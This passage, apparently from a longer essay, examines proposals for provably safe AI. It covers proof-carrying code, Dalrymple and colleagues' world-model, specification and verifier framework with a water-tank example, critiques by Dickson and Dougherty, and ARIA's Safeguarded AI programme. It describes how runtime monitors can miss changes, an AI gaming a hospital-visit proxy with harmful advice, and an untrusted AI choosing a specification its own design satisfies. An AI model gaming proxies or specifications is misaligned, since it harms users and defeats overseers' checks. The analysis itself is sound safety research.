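They want to extend this from programs to machines. Computer chips would run only software that carries a proof. Secure hardware would check each action of a drone, robot or factory against a formal specification before allowing it. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus, has a laboratory make it and releases it from drones. The design program would have to prove that its design was harmless to humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would start without a proof of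 safety. The terrorists would have to get past all of these checks, but somebody would have to define "safe" separately for viruses, synthesis machines and drones.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover an algorithm and turn it into ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark described a small example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool studied a black-box system that could add numbers and produced Python code that did the same. His team then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has a short, undisputed specification. For harder cases, Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete.

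### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right

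Suppose a block of flats has a 1,000-litre water tank that must never overflow. Every ten seconds, an AI system decides whether to run the pump that fills it. Let h be the water level in litres and r the sensor's reading.

- World model: the pump adds at most 50 litres in ten seconds, and nothing else adds water. Residents may draw any amount. The reading is within 10 litres of the true level.
- Specification: h ≤ 1,000 at all times.
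- Guard: a small program lets the pump run for the next ten seconds only if r ≤ 940.

Suppose the level is at most 1,000 now. If the reading is 940 or less, the true level is at most 950, so the pump can raise it to 1,000 at most. If the reading is higher, the pump stays off and the level can't rise. In both cases the level is still at most 1,000 ten seconds later, and the same argument applies to the next ten seconds. A tank that starts at 1,000 or less therefore never overflows. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it holds even if the AI is trying to cause a flood.

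Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest | The tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | 1: a simulator that is itself a black box | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world | About 3 |
| Specification, 0 to 7 | 2: natural language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 3 |
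| Verifier, 0 to 10 | 2: a standard set of tests | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read | 10 |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. A level 8 verifier searches through the possible cases and can calculate how much it has not yet covered.

The highest level for world models is less impressive than it sounds, because without a world model one can prove only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, one can prove that in every possible world the guard's code never answers "run" to a reading above 940, but this alone does not guarantee that the floor stays dry.

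### What a proof leaves out

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such guarantees will not soon cover the AI threats that worry people most. He reasons that proofs are about symbols, and engineers have no complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent.

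Quinn Dougherty reached a similar conclusion after four years of working with proof assistants and four or five failed attempts to solve AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The first mistake listed in *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof* is worrying about the wrong gap. A proof closes the gap between the specification and the program, but the gap between the world and the specification does more damage.

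### Defining harm

The tank has a clear limit of 1,000 litres, but a company that wants to prove its chatbot never gives harmful advice first has to define "harmful". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases, and that whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the recipient. They also consider forbidding only advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but the verifier then needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a program. The same requirement made FIPA's "inform" impossible to check.

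A company could instead use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the number of users who go to hospital within a week of asking for medical advice. In ordinary use, good advice might well keep this number low. But a system that plans to keep it low could tell people with chest pains to stay at home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people or machines try to optimize it. The more capable the system, the more accurately the proxy has to match what people care about.

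A specification could also contain a neural network trained on examples to recognise what people call harm. Dalrymple and colleagues place this at level 4 of their scale. The proof would then be only as reliable as the network, and the word "harmful" in a controlled-English rule raises the same problem.

Dougherty thinks the problem is worse than a shortage of good definitions, because no practical specification language can express the properties that matter most, such as whether an AI system is deceiving its users. These properties are hard enough to define to a mathematician's satisfaction, and a definition for a computer must be even more precise.

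### Modelling people and the physical world

Residents may use the tank unpredictably, so the proof covers every amount they could draw. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using this technique, called nondeterminism, to include people in a world model without predicting what they will do.

The disadvantage appears when the engineers also want to guarantee that the tank never runs dry. The pump delivers 5 litres a second. If the residents together draw 8, a tank with 900 litres is empty after five minutes, and no controller can prevent it. The engineers have to assume some limit on what people draw, and the guarantee fails if the residents exceed it. People can react to a chatbot in so many ways that a model allowing all of them would support hardly any guarantee. Dickson points out that a chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, so the modeller wouldn't know whose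 minds to include.

He considers biology just as difficult. He argues that predicting precisely what an unknown virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was near the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he estimates that such proofs would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

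Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system dangerous enough to take control would need to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be too. This argument is weak because an attacker has to predict the outcome of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out all such plans. Their better reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine those assumptions.

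### Knowing the starting conditions

Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on what human cells contain, which somebody has to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest inferring the missing facts from data, with cautious allowance for error. Dickson objects that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. He cites a project in which Google scientists spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

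The tank needs only one measurement, and the proof allows for an error of 10 litres. The difficulty therefore depends on what the specification describes. It is small for a tank, and also for most software because engineers can set its starting state, but it is enormous for a claim about human health.

### Keeping the proof true of the machine

Suppose a plumber replaces the tank's pump with one that delivers 8 litres a second. The proof is still mathematically correct, but it applies to the old pump. The new pump adds 80 litres in ten seconds and can raise the level from 950 to 1,030 litres.

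Dalrymple and colleagues address this in their example of a self-driving car. While the car is driving, a monitor checks whether the assumptions in the world model still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows fewer safety rules, which depend on weaker assumptions. In the tank example, the old pump adds at most 300 litres a minute, so with the sensor's errors the reading can rise by at most 320 litres a minute. A monitor could shut off the water if the reading rises faster than that.

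This would reveal the new pump at night, when nobody draws water and the reading rises by at least 460 litres a minute, but it could fail during the day. If the residents draw 3 litres a second, the level rises by 300 litres a minute, as it would with the old pump on a quiet night. If they all turn off their taps when the level reaches 950, the tank may overflow before the monitor detects anything.

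Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises a more fundamental version of the problem, which is that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can forbid a system from leaving those conditions. They seem right about this, and physical theories are replaced much less often than equipment such as pumps.

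Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that reveals tampering, which would help when an inspector can visit the machine. But someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check what is running at the other end, so Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

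### Doubts about relying on proofs at all

Dougherty's other two objections would apply even to a specification that everyone accepted. Suppose an alien sends a one-gigabyte file, presented as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and a proof checker accepts it. Dougherty would count this as evidence but not feel obliged to believe it, because nobody could read enough of the file to understand it. When a reader objected that computers hardly ever make errors, Dougherty replied that a bug in the checker or a mistake in formalising the problem was more likely.

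Small proof checkers largely answer the worry about bugs. Omohundro mentions a 350-line checker that verifies all 40,000 theorems in the Metamath collection in a few seconds and is short enough for many people to read. People still have to check that the proof is of the right statement.

The other objection is that a company that cares about proofs will attract staff who care about proofs and lose those who care about users, so its competitors will make the products that spread, including dangerous ones. Dougherty's evidence is that the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which moved fast, is worth far more than Cardano, which relied on formal verification. This evidence is weak, and Dougherty admits that Ethereum's head start probably explains most of the difference. Proofs have also become much cheaper, but developers can still choose not to use them. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want worldwide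 regulation under which powerful hardware would run only proven code.

### Which replies meet which objections

The simplest reply is to restrict the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of known sequences, the specification requires only that no listed sequence occurs in anything the machine makes. Nobody has to define harm, simulate a body or measure its cells. However, a new virus would not be on the list, and a customer could order the two halves of a listed sequence separately, like the purchasing agent that split its payment. A commenter under Dickson's essay complained that he had ignored such narrow proposals and attacked an impossible one. The complaint is only partly fair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also hoped to prove, in a passage Dickson quotes, that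 the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound".

Probabilistic bounds are a reply to the objection that the model and the starting conditions are uncertain. Dickson writes that the advocates mostly want failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept an upper limit on the probability of harm. Bridge engineers reduced failures without a perfect model of a river. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

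They also give a formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system with a proof will meet its specification for n steps with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step every ten seconds, the tank goes through about 3.15 million steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 4 per cent chance of a year without an overflow. The true chance is probably far higher, since most errors in the model would not cause an overflow. To guarantee 99 per cent, ε would have to be about 3 in a billion, or roughly one error in a century. An engineer might defend that figure for a pump that thousands of buildings have used for decades. For a new kind of AI system acting among people, nobody would know ε, and the formula can't be used to calculate it.

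A third reply is that AI could write the models and specifications and people could review them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two candidates differ. This reduces the labour of modelling, but it does not supply missing measurements or settle what counts as harm. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, and he was clearly right about proofs. Agents have since also learned to write good specifications for short programs, but this is still a long way from modelling the human body.

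Finally, researchers can seek guarantees only about software and hardware, not about society. This answers the most objections, because engineers can define a program's correct behaviour, set its starting state and control most of its surroundings. Both critics welcome it. Dickson expects verification to keep improving the code that runs power plants and cars. Dougherty agreed enthusiastically when an engineer who works on software for self-driving cars proposed proving properties of the ordinary code around a neural network, such as the absence of memory leaks in a module. But correct code around a chatbot doesn't make its advice harmless, and Hatfield-Dodds, who also favours verified software, says such software is no substitute for work on AI safety.

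### Omohundro and his readers on turning wishes into specifications

In an online discussion of the proposal, Omohundro wrote that an untrusted AI can write the design and the proof, and a small checker then accepts or rejects them. He was replying to a reader who thought the proposal depended on trustworthy AI. He acknowledged that somebody also has to write the rules, but noted that people already do this for dangerous technology. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, has detailed rules for biohazard laboratories. The first version of the proposal would probably be such rules in a form that a computer can check.

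One reader liked the approach but doubted that anyone could express the things people care about in a formal language. The reader asked whether anyone was trying to convert natural-language specifications into formal ones, and recalled a NASA project in which experts wrote down a spacecraft's safety requirements using a standard template and researchers then invented a logic that could express them. Another reader saw how to avoid trusting an AI once there was a specification, but expected to need an AI to produce the right specification.

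This second reader found the weak point. An untrusted AI that writes both the specification and the proof can choose a rule that its design satisfies. Existing safety rules are a sensible starting point because experts have tested them in practice, but they are still in English, and in the hospital experiment "confirmation of the exact content" became confirmation of the patient's identity. The NASA approach is safer because the template limits what the experts can write, but it requires experts who already know what they want.

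### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to use AI in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical safety guarantees, in the hope of persuading the world that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) that nine teams were working on applications.

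The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA put the £18 million into tools that let AI agents write formal models and proofs and let people review them.

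ARIA then dropped the next round of applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. The dropped round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of making AI available than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's programme page *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the May 2026 programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This supports Dougherty's doubt that proofs will restrain developers who don't want them.

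In the thesis, Ammann also takes several of the objections seriously. She lists as an open problem how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about the system in question. She wants affected people to have a say in which risks a specification accepts. She writes that ARIA's approach does not require blind trust in AI, but that how much AI can contribute still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. This position is more cautious than Omohundro's.

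The main evidence that verified software can withstand attack comes from HACMS, an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood repeated attacks by expert teams on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs took a great deal of human work, and ARIA wants to find out whether AI can produce similar proofs for much larger systems. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect internet connections between power stations, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

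As of 2 December 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The earlier application teams may finish their work. One team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing tools with companies. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's page does not report measured results from any working system.
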